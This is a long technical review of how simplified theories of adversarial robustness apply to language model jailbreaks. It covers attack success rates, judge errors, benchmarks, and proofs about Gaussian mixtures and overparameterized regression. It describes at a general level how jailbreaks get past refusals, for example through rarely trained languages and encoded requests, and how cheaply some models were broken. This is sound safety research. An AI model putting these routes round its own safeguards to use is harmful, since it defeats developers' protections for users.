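# How well simplified theories of robustness have predicted the vulnerabilities of language models

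## What simplified models of robustness are and what counts as a prediction

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving well when its inputs are unusual or have been altered to make it fail. Researchers have studied it for well over a decade, at first mostly in systems that filter spam or label photographs. Much of the theory comes from even simpler settings, such as a classifier that draws one straight boundary between two groups of points. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much more complicated, and nobody can yet prove much about a large one directly. The theory therefore helps with AI safety only where its claims also hold when researchers measure real language models.

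### How language models learn to refuse, and how they fail

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In post-training, which is the main source of refusals, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people rate highly.

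Alignment training is imperfect, partly because human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behavior. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal into three models of eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability and could still be corrected through small edits. No method achieved all three.

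An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The classic case is a photograph whose pixels an attacker shifts very slightly, until a classifier mislabels it. Write x for the photograph, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes f(x + δ) differ from y. The robust error is the error rate against an attacker who always finds such a change if there is one:

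robust error = probability, over examples (x, y), that some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary error rate. The limit ε is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and spend. For example, an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes do the most damage, while one who can only send messages to a chatbot has to work from its replies.

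A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines adversarial examples broadly enough ("misclassification or misbehavior") to include many jailbreaks. But jailbreaks differ from altered images in a way that matters for theory. Researchers limit how much an attacker may change a photograph of a cat because the attack is interesting only if the photograph still shows a cat. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that jailbreaks have no equivalent requirement. The model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the input, so there is no obvious limit on how far the attacker may go.

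A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it does not require an attacker. For instance, some researchers report that chatbots behave harmfully more often when the conversation is in a language that made up little of their training data. A native speaker asking an ordinary question can run into this shift by accident, but someone can also exploit it as a jailbreak by choosing such a language to get past a refusal.

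The standard defense against attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it to handle the attacked inputs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) did this in rounds, on language models fine-tuned as classifiers. In each round, the researchers made 200 new attacked examples against the current version of the model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. Developers can only train against failures that somebody has already found, which is one reason the contest between attackers and developers has gone on so long.

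### How researchers measure attack success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests (or of test inputs) on which an attack works. For jailbreaks it takes a set of harmful requests, an attack that rewrites them, and a judge that labels the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J, equal to 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. For requests P₁ to Pₙ, an attack τ and a target system L, this gives:

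attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

The judge works from the original request as well as the answer, because the rewritten version may hide what the attacker wants.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a drug trial. It is meant to estimate the chance of a truly harmful answer across the whole range of requests that matter, under a stated threat model. Two success rates are worth comparing only if they estimate comparable things. Comparing the success rate for one attempt per request with the rate for the best of many attempts is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

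*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Without the plain requests for comparison, a reader would attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

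The judge, an ensemble of language models, is the least reliable part of the measurement. When checked against human labels on 859 answers, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that such false alarms directly inflate the attack success rate. A judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% unsafe answers on any set, even one with no harmful answers, yet the benchmark's reported rate under attack was about half that. The judge must therefore have raised false alarms at a lower rate on the benchmark than on the human-labeled answers, but the published figures don't show how much lower. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against reading the absolute rates as precise.

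A model can also reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores refusal of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones.

### Why theorists simplify

A simplified model, or toy model, is a mathematical or miniature setting in which researchers can derive robustness or control everything that affects it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares such settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and which helped them build intuition for messier systems.

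One of their examples is the linearized network. Take a network with weights θ that start at θ₀, and keep only the first-order effect of changing them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training such a network with squared error is ordinary linear regression on a fixed set of features, so theorists can calculate its expected error in advance, often accurately. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to this regime. But real networks learn new features, while a linearized network's features stay fixed, so the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

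Simon and colleagues also favor accurate predictions of average behavior over proofs about the worst case. That preference is harder to maintain in the study of robustness, where the attacker looks for the worst case.

The families of simplified model that bear on language models differ a good deal in how much they leave out.

- Linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures (data made of bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class) are simple enough for exact formulas, and they show how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output.
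- Overparameterized models have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and theorists study what fitting the data exactly does to the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes.
- Small transformers, miniature versions of the architecture behind language models, learn to do regression from examples in the prompt, and some are simple enough to analyze exactly.
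- A theorem about attack length relates robustness to how much text the attacker controls, and researchers have tested it on five chat models.
- Mixture models treat a language model as a blend of several behaviors and a prompt as something that shifts the balance between them.
- Statistical models of repeated attempts treat each try at a jailbreak as a draw with some chance of success.
- Linear models of fine-tuning treat further training as a modest step away from the pretrained weights, and ask what that step does to performance on shifted data.
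- Linear accounts of refusal hold that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses.

A standing objection to simplified models, described by Liu (2026) in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, is that what works in the toy may fail in the real model, or may work there for different reasons. Liu recommends moving from one to the other in small steps, changing the network or the data but not both. A student of Liu's had reproduced an odd behavior of an image generator in a tiny network with two-dimensional data, but the measure that worked in the toy did not transfer. Liu suggested keeping the full-size network and cutting the data down to ten images. If the behavior changes at one of these steps, the researcher knows which simplification caused the change.

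### Matching the quantities

Testing a theorem on a language model requires deciding what the theorem's symbols stand for in the model. Some of these choices are natural, and others are close to arbitrary.

| In the simplified model | Nearest quantity in a language model | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size, ε | Length of the text an attacker may add, number of attempts, or cost of the attack | Poor: text is discrete, and no agreed distance applies |
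| Number of samples | Pretraining text, safety-training examples, attacked examples, or examples in the prompt | Fair, once the researcher has picked one |
| Number of parameters | Number of weights | Easy to count, but in a linear classifier it is tied to the number of input features |
| Robust error | Attack success rate | Loose: a judge's opinion replaces the correct label, and only the attacks tried count |

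Perturbation size is the hardest part of the simplified models to apply to text. A pixel can change by any small amount, so ε can shrink smoothly toward zero. The smallest possible change to a text swaps, adds or removes a whole piece of it, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some evaluators measure the attacker's effort instead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to break four leading models reliably. Two held up, and the other two could be broken for under $300 each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. Effort is probably closer to what a defender cares about, but ε doesn't mean effort in any of the proofs, and the effort needed falls whenever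 someone invents a more efficient attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

Robust error also differs from attack success rate in that it assumes a perfect attacker, while a measured success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Even with a faultless judge, the measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case rate for the same requests and the same limits on the attacker. Automated search finds near-worst cases fairly well for small image changes, but Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human experts still beat it at attacking language models. The two models that withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's test may be robust, or a better attack may succeed against them.

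The word "harmful" has no formal definition. Some papers count an attack as successful if the model does not refuse, others if it makes a real attempt at an answer, and others if the answer would serve the harmful purpose. People do not fully agree either. When nine reviewers labeled 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, 0.63 on whether an answer gave practical help, and 0.54 on whether it treated the harm as acceptable. This problem does not arise in a Gaussian mixture, because the correct label is part of the definition of the data.

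### Four strengths of prediction

Theories also differ in how much they commit to. Take adversarial training as an example, with made-up figures:

1. A weakness exists: a model trained only on clean data will make mistakes on slightly altered inputs.
2. An effect has a direction: more attacked examples in training will lower the robust error.
3. A curve has a shape: the robust error will fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attacked examples.
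4. A quantity has a value: with 10,000 attacked examples, the robust error will be 12%.

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a theory gains little support from predicting that the next system will have one. Predicting the direction of an effect is a better test, although a random guess would be right half the time. The shape of a curve is harder to guess, but many curves look alike over a short stretch, so testing a predicted shape requires a wide range of data. One series of models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* runs from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500, which is the sort of range that can distinguish between curves. Simplified models rarely predict the right numbers, though some in physics do. The Ising model, a very crude picture of neighboring atoms in a magnet, reproduces the sudden loss of magnetism on heating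 and even gives the correct temperature for some materials.

Errors by the judge do not hurt all four equally. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share a of the safe answers and misses a share b of the harmful ones. Then:

measured rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true rate

As long as the error rates a and b stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the measured rate rises whenever the true rate does, so a prediction of direction can still be tested. But the errors lift and flatten the curve, so a power law, for instance, no longer looks like one, and the measured numbers are wrong. With the error rates that Maple and colleagues found against human labels, a true rise of ten percentage points would show up as less than five. If the error rates change along the axis of the graph, say because longer attacks draw stranger answers that confuse the judge, even the direction is in doubt.

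### Predictions and explanations

When a prediction is made matters as much as how strong it is. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks that disguise a request with codes or unusual characters did comparatively badly. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have answered harmlessly because they failed to decode the request, not because of safety training. This may well be right, but if the attacks had done well, the same account would have explained that too, since the models could have decoded the request without their safety training extending to the disguised form. The result does not support an explanation that fits either outcome, at least until someone separately measures which models can decode which disguises.

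A formula with three adjustable constants will closely fit almost any smooth rise, so a good fit mostly shows that the rise was smooth. Researchers make a prediction when they set the constants using part of the data, such as the smaller models or the first hundred attempts, and then forecast the rest.

The most important facts about each theory below are which of the four strengths its prediction had and whether theorists made it before anyone had measured the answer. A theorem can count as a prediction in one field but not in another. Researchers had found adversarial images by 2013, and most proofs about why such images exist came later, as explanations. Those that appeared before chatbots and their jailbreaks can still count as predictions about language models, provided that someone can say what ε stands for in that setting.

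## Proofs about linear classifiers and Gaussian mixtures

Linear classifiers and Gaussian mixtures are the oldest of the simplified models. Most of the proofs about them date from 2014 to 2020, when researchers were trying to explain why image classifiers misclassified altered pictures that looked unchanged to people.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. On that view, adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets throughout the space of images, much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

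A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total, w · x, is positive or negative. Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by at most ε and wants to lower the total. The best attack subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each coordinate then contributes a drop of ε times the absolute value of its weight:

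largest drop in the total = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

If there are d coordinates and the weights have average size m, the drop is εmd, so it grows with d even though the limit ε stays the same. Even a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its effects mostly cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues then attacked neural networks as if they were linear, changing each image in a single step computed from the network's slope at that image. A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the attack changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A deep network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits altered in the same way. An attack this crude should mostly fail if adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets of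 the input space.

### An exact formula for the robust error

The Gaussian mixture makes the argument precise. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each input come from a cloud centered at yμ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For a classifier with weights w, the quantity y(w · x) is positive when the answer is right. It follows a bell curve with mean w · μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from it, and the classifier errs when the result falls below zero. Hence:

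robust error = Φ(−(w · μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If there are 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.03 and σ = 1, and the weights equal the means, then w · μ = 9, ‖w‖₁ = 300 and ‖w‖₂ = 3, so the formula reduces to Φ(−(3 − 100ε)).

| Attacker's limit, ε | Robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.13% |
| 0.03 | 50% |
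| 0.06 | 99.87% |

A change of 0.03 is only 3% of the natural spread in each coordinate. If the changes had random signs, they would raise the error by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Better training would not help against an attacker who chooses the signs, because at ε = 0.03 the attacker can move both classes onto the same center, where no classifier of any kind can do better than guessing. At ε = 0.06 the attacker can swap the two centers.

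Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the role of dimension in this argument. More pixels increase the effect of the attack, but they also increase the ordinary total w · x, so the ratio between the two stays the same. To check, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. At both sizes, a linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool it were equally visible. They also built a pair of image classes with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Any change that fooled the linear classifier had to turn the right half gray, which a person would notice.

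The formula shows when this objection holds. If every coordinate has mean m and the weights equal the means, the robust error is Φ(−√d(m − ε)/σ), and the attacker reaches 50% at ε = m. Enlarging a picture doesn't change m, so Tanay and Griffin are right that it makes no difference. But with more coordinates, a classifier can also be accurate when each one is less informative. To keep the ordinary error at 0.13% with σ = 1, m has to be 0.3 with a hundred coordinates, 0.03 with ten thousand and 0.003 with a million, and the change the attacker needs shrinks at the same rate. The danger therefore comes from combining many weak clues, which high dimension makes possible but doesn't require.

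### Whether neural networks are linear enough

A real network is not linear, so the argument needs it to be nearly linear around a typical input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved this for ReLU networks with random weights. ReLU networks are a common type whose output is made of many linear pieces joined at the edges. If the depth is fixed and no layer is too narrow, a change of about 1/√d of the input vector's length, where d is its number of dimensions, is very likely to flip the sign of the output. The paper left open whether the same is true of trained networks. It also proved that sufficiently deep random networks compute almost a constant, so an attacker can barely change their output by changing the input.

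*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient-based training of two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data leads to a network that performs well on new data but is not robust. Robust networks exist for the same data, so the lack of robustness in this setting comes from the training rather than from a limit on what the network can represent.

Evidence from real image classifiers gives the linear argument less support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie on different linear pieces of a network, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because a path can cross many pieces while the slope hardly changes, and the proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires only that the slope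 stay steady. A stronger objection is the finding, cited in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that classifiers that are less linear are not more robust. Near-linearity may be enough to make a network vulnerable, but it is a poor predictor of which networks are vulnerable.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack designed for one image classifier often works on another with a different design or different training data, which would be hard to explain if adversarial examples were accidents of a particular network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a change to an image that fools one of them also fools the others.

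The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose two people each collect 1,000 examples from the two clouds, flip the signs of those in the negative class, and use the average as their classifier's weights. Each set of weights is the true mean plus its own noise. An attacker who knows one classifier's weights needs an ε of about 0.025 to bring it to 50% error, while an attacker who knows only the other classifier's weights needs about 0.046. With 10,000 examples each, both figures are close to 0.030. More data makes the classifiers more alike, so an attack loses less of its strength when transferred from one to the other.

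Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea by comparing the mistakes of different models on the same attacked digits. When both models erred, a simple linear model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a strongly nonlinear model did so 54.3% of the time. Shared linear behavior therefore accounts for a good part of the transfer but not all of it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer a newer explanation that could add to this one in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their account, when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the representations must overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, so attacks transfer between them.

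### Why robustness needs more data

In the worked example, no classifier could have been robust at ε = 0.03. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a case where a robust classifier exists but the learner has to find it from examples. The data again come from two Gaussian clouds, but now the mean has length √d, as it would if every coordinate were +1 or −1, and the noise σ is on the order of d^(1/4).

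One example is enough to bring the ordinary error down to at most 1%, if the classifier uses that example multiplied by its label as its weights. These weights are very noisy, but across thousands of coordinates the noise mostly cancels in w · μ. It doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so every badly estimated weight helps the attacker.

Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n. As long as noise dominates the weights, the attack lowers the total by roughly εdσ/√n. The classifier withstands the attack only if this is smaller than the signal, which is about d, so n must exceed roughly ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d. With d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, a single example gives an ordinary error of about 0.3% and a robust error of around 70%. Four examples bring the robust error down to about 3%. The difference in the number of examples needed is small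 at this size, but it grows with the square root of the dimension.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of about one half. With so few examples, the class centers remain so uncertain that an attacker can shift both classes onto the same point, given what the learner knows. The same shift works against every method, so the attack transfers between all of them. It also works if all the test inputs shift this way for reasons unrelated to the model, so the theorem covers a kind of distribution shift as well.

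The theorem depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate of the original data is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. Text is also discrete, but attacks on it change whole words, so rounding can't undo them.

Two papers from 2019 found that the extra examples need no labels, which makes them much cheaper to collect. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* shows that a classifier trained on a few labeled examples can label the rest, and that training on the result gives high robust accuracy where the labeled examples alone could not. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* proves that, in the same Gaussian model, the number of unlabeled examples needed matches Schmidt and colleagues' figure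 up to a constant factor.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes Gaussian cases in which adversarial training falls further behind standard training as examples are added. Whether this happens depends on the attacker's strength.

The prediction did fairly well on images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. It learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones, while its ordinary accuracy on new images was about 87%. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy. As the theory would suggest, rounding pixels helped on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, but not on CIFAR-10.

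### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem that more data would not solve. One coordinate is a strong clue, equal to the label with probability p and to its opposite otherwise. The other d coordinates are weak clues, each with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the weak clues match those in the worked example and together give 99.87% accuracy. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can reverse the weak clues completely but can barely change the strong one.

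Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against such an attacker. With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%.

The strong clue is wrong in 5% of natural inputs, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of these. If an attacker reverses the weak clues on an input whose strong clue is right, the result looks exactly like a natural input from the other class whose strong clue is wrong. The classifier must treat the two alike, so it is right about the attacked input only when it would be wrong about the natural one, at most a fifth of the time. Inputs with a correct strong clue make up 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. Making the errors on other inputs instead would raise robust accuracy less, so 19% is the upper limit. A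 classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the observed loss of accuracy to training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Even if a perfect classifier exists, they argued, actual models may get their accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, and will lose some of it when training removes those features. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) supports them with a simple learning problem whose best solution is both accurate and robust, but where adversarial training on limited data still lowers ordinary accuracy. Developers can therefore lose accuracy in practice even where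 the loss isn't inevitable.

Some Gaussian mixtures have no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best weights against an attacker who can move the input only a limited overall distance: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where the matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary and the number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's limit. If all coordinates are independent and equally noisy, adding τ only rescales the weights, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If the noise is unequal, the two classifiers generally differ. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when one class has more examples than the other, no classifier minimizes both the error with an attacker and the error without one.

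Adversarial training did reduce ordinary accuracy on images. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to resist changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, its accuracy under attack rose from zero to 41.93%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.20% to 79.57%. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by only about two points, even with the largest changes of this kind that they tested. With very few MNIST training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, so whether it helps or hurts depends on the amount of training data.

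### A Gaussian result that failed on images

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, found a case in which the simplified model is badly misleading. Hayes trained a linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds against an attacker far stronger than any in the theorems above. Training mostly succeeded, even though the attacker could push every training example well past the boundary into the other class, making nearly every example look mislabeled.

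When the attacker's limit ε is larger than a coordinate's mean μ, a training step on average raises a negative weight by an amount proportional to ε + μ and lowers a positive one by an amount proportional to ε − μ. Because the upward steps are larger, the weight is positive most of the time. With ε = 1.5μ, Hayes gives a cycle in which the weight takes five positive values for every negative one. In one dimension, a positive weight is enough for the classifier to work. Even when ε was twenty times the mean, the classifier reached 84.06% accuracy on clean data, when the best possible was 84.13%.

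Hayes then trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 against very strong attacks. With changes of up to about half the brightness range, accuracy never rose above 10%, the same as random guessing.

This result shows that a proof can depend on how easy the Gaussian problem is. Roughly the right direction is enough to solve it, and the dependence can go unnoticed until the same experiment fails on harder data. The result is not a counterexample to the theorems of Schmidt and Tsipras. Hayes notes that it does not contradict the trade-off and has no bearing on how robust the final classifier is.

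Gaussian theory can work on real data if someone checks how well the data fit it. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) first pass images through a pretrained network, whose internal representations are close to a Gaussian mixture even though the pixels are not. They prove that guarantees for the exact mixture weaken only gradually as the real distribution departs from it. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their classifier matched or beat other methods with proofs of robustness.

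### Predictions for language models

Carried over to language models, these proofs make four predictions.

A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs because it combines many weak clues will fail on inputs chosen to make those clues misleading. For jailbreaks, the natural counterpart of the classifier's answer is the language model's decision to refuse. The argument applies most directly if that decision is close to linear in the model's internal activity, which researchers have examined separately. The argument predicts only that a weakness exists.

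Attacks transfer between models, and the proofs predict that models that learn more similar things from their data should share more weaknesses. Keeping a model's weights secret would therefore not reliably protect it if an attacker had access to another model trained on much the same text.

Under the theorem, robustness needs more data than ordinary performance does, and the amount needed scales as ε²√d. For text, d is as hard to define as ε, since it could be the number of words in the prompt or the number of values the model uses to represent them. This leaves the qualitative prediction that robustness needs more data, which others have tested on language models of different sizes. Kumano's work comes closest to carrying the theorem over to language models. It proves that simplified transformers that learn a Gaussian task from examples in the prompt need more of those examples to be robust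 than to be accurate. The result is about the amount of data in the prompt, not in the training set.

Finally, making a model robust can lower its ordinary performance. In Kumano's transformers this can happen even with unlimited data. A chatbot might become less capable in general or refuse harmless requests, and researchers have looked for such effects in language models too. The proofs give no figure for the loss. They imply one only where the model's ordinary performance depends on clues that an attacker can reverse, and nobody has listed those clues for a language model.

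## Proofs about models with more parameters than data

We can learn little from the Gaussian proofs about how model size affects robustness, because a linear classifier has exactly one weight per input coordinate. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and such an overparameterized network can fit its training data exactly, including any mistakes in it. Theorists have reached two conclusions that seem to conflict: exact fitting makes a model easier to attack, and only a very large model can fit its data robustly.

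### Fitting noisy data exactly

Least-squares regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, w · x, using the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training examples. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many choices fit every example exactly. For instance, if the only example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2, the weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit it but give different predictions for other inputs. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, here (1, 1).

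*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to this solution if the weights start at zero. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction that is absent from the training data. The minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit they can reach this way.

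Hastie and colleagues calculated how well it predicts. Suppose there are n examples and p weights, the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the true weights have length r, and the noise in y has variance σ². Write γ for p/n. When γ is above 1, the error on new inputs, beyond the noise that nobody could predict, is close to:

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The first term is the error from lost signal, since n examples give information about only n of the p directions. The second is the error from fitting the noise, which is very large when p is just above n and shrinks as p grows, because the noise spreads over more weights. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess error is 10.5 at γ = 1.1, 3.5 at γ = 2 and 4.6 at γ = 10. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5, so at γ = 10 the noise does almost no harm, but most of the signal is lost. The error may be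 lower on real inputs. Hastie and colleagues found that when many coordinates reflect a few hidden factors, the error can keep falling as the model grows, as it often does in neural networks.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which a linear model that fits noisy data exactly predicts almost as well as the true weights. The inputs need a few directions with large variance, which carry the signal, and a great many with small variance, where the fitted noise has little effect on predictions.

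Suppose the inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.0001, and the model trains on 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1. The weak parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the model can fit the noise in one example by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to its weights. This hardly affects its predictions for the other examples or for new inputs. Fitting all the noise this way adds about 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 to the excess error, and estimating the 10 strong weights adds about 10/1,000 = 0.01. The total excess error is about 2% of the noise variance.

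It is unclear how far this extends beyond regression. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their assumptions fail even for linearized networks. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that if the fit minimizes some other measure of the weights' size, such as the sum of their absolute values, benign overfitting can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian.

### The same fit under attack

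An attacker can deliberately line up an input with the stored noise, which rarely happens by chance. In the example, the stored noise gives the weights an extra component of length 10, so changing the input by a distance ε in that component's direction moves the prediction by 10ε. A change of 0.1, about 2% of a typical input's length of about 4.5, moves the prediction by one standard deviation of the noise, which is around seven times the model's typical excess error.

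The conditions for benign overfitting make the problem worse. For the model to retain the signal, the total variance of the weak directions must be small compared with the number of examples, but the smaller it is, the larger the weights must be to fit the noise. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Hao and Zhang that the error under attack can grow without limit in settings where the ordinary error approaches the best possible.

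Ridge regression reduces the danger by adding a penalty for long weights, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly. In the example, a penalty that leaves 90% of the noise unfitted shrinks the extra component from 10 to 1. If the true weights have length 1, the excess error stays at about 2%, so a developer looking only at ordinary test error would see almost no reason to add the penalty.

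Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that clean data doesn't solve this. Their training labels contain no errors, and their attacker may change an input only in directions perpendicular to the true weights, so the right answer never changes. They split the error in the learned weights into the parallel error, which is the shortfall along the true weights, and the orthogonal error, which is the weight in directions that should have none. The squares of both contribute equally to ordinary test error, but this attacker can exploit only the orthogonal error.

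With twice as many weights as examples, true weights of length 1 and an attacker's limit of 0.4, their formula gives these values:

| Ridge penalty | Parallel error, squared | Orthogonal error, squared | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact fit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The improvement from 0.77 to 0.75 is modest. Still, even with no noise to fit, the exact fit has the lowest ordinary error but not the lowest error under attack.

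Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers with adversarial training. Once a classifier resisted every attack on its training examples, weakening the penalty further made it substantially worse on new ones. Stopping training early helped, both for these classifiers and for small neural networks that told handwritten 1s from 3s. Giving some training examples the wrong label also helped the linear classifiers, because they could then no longer fit every example, but a well-chosen penalty worked better. In this setting, a classifier that resists the attacker also resists a limited shift in the average input, so the result applies to one kind of distribution shift.

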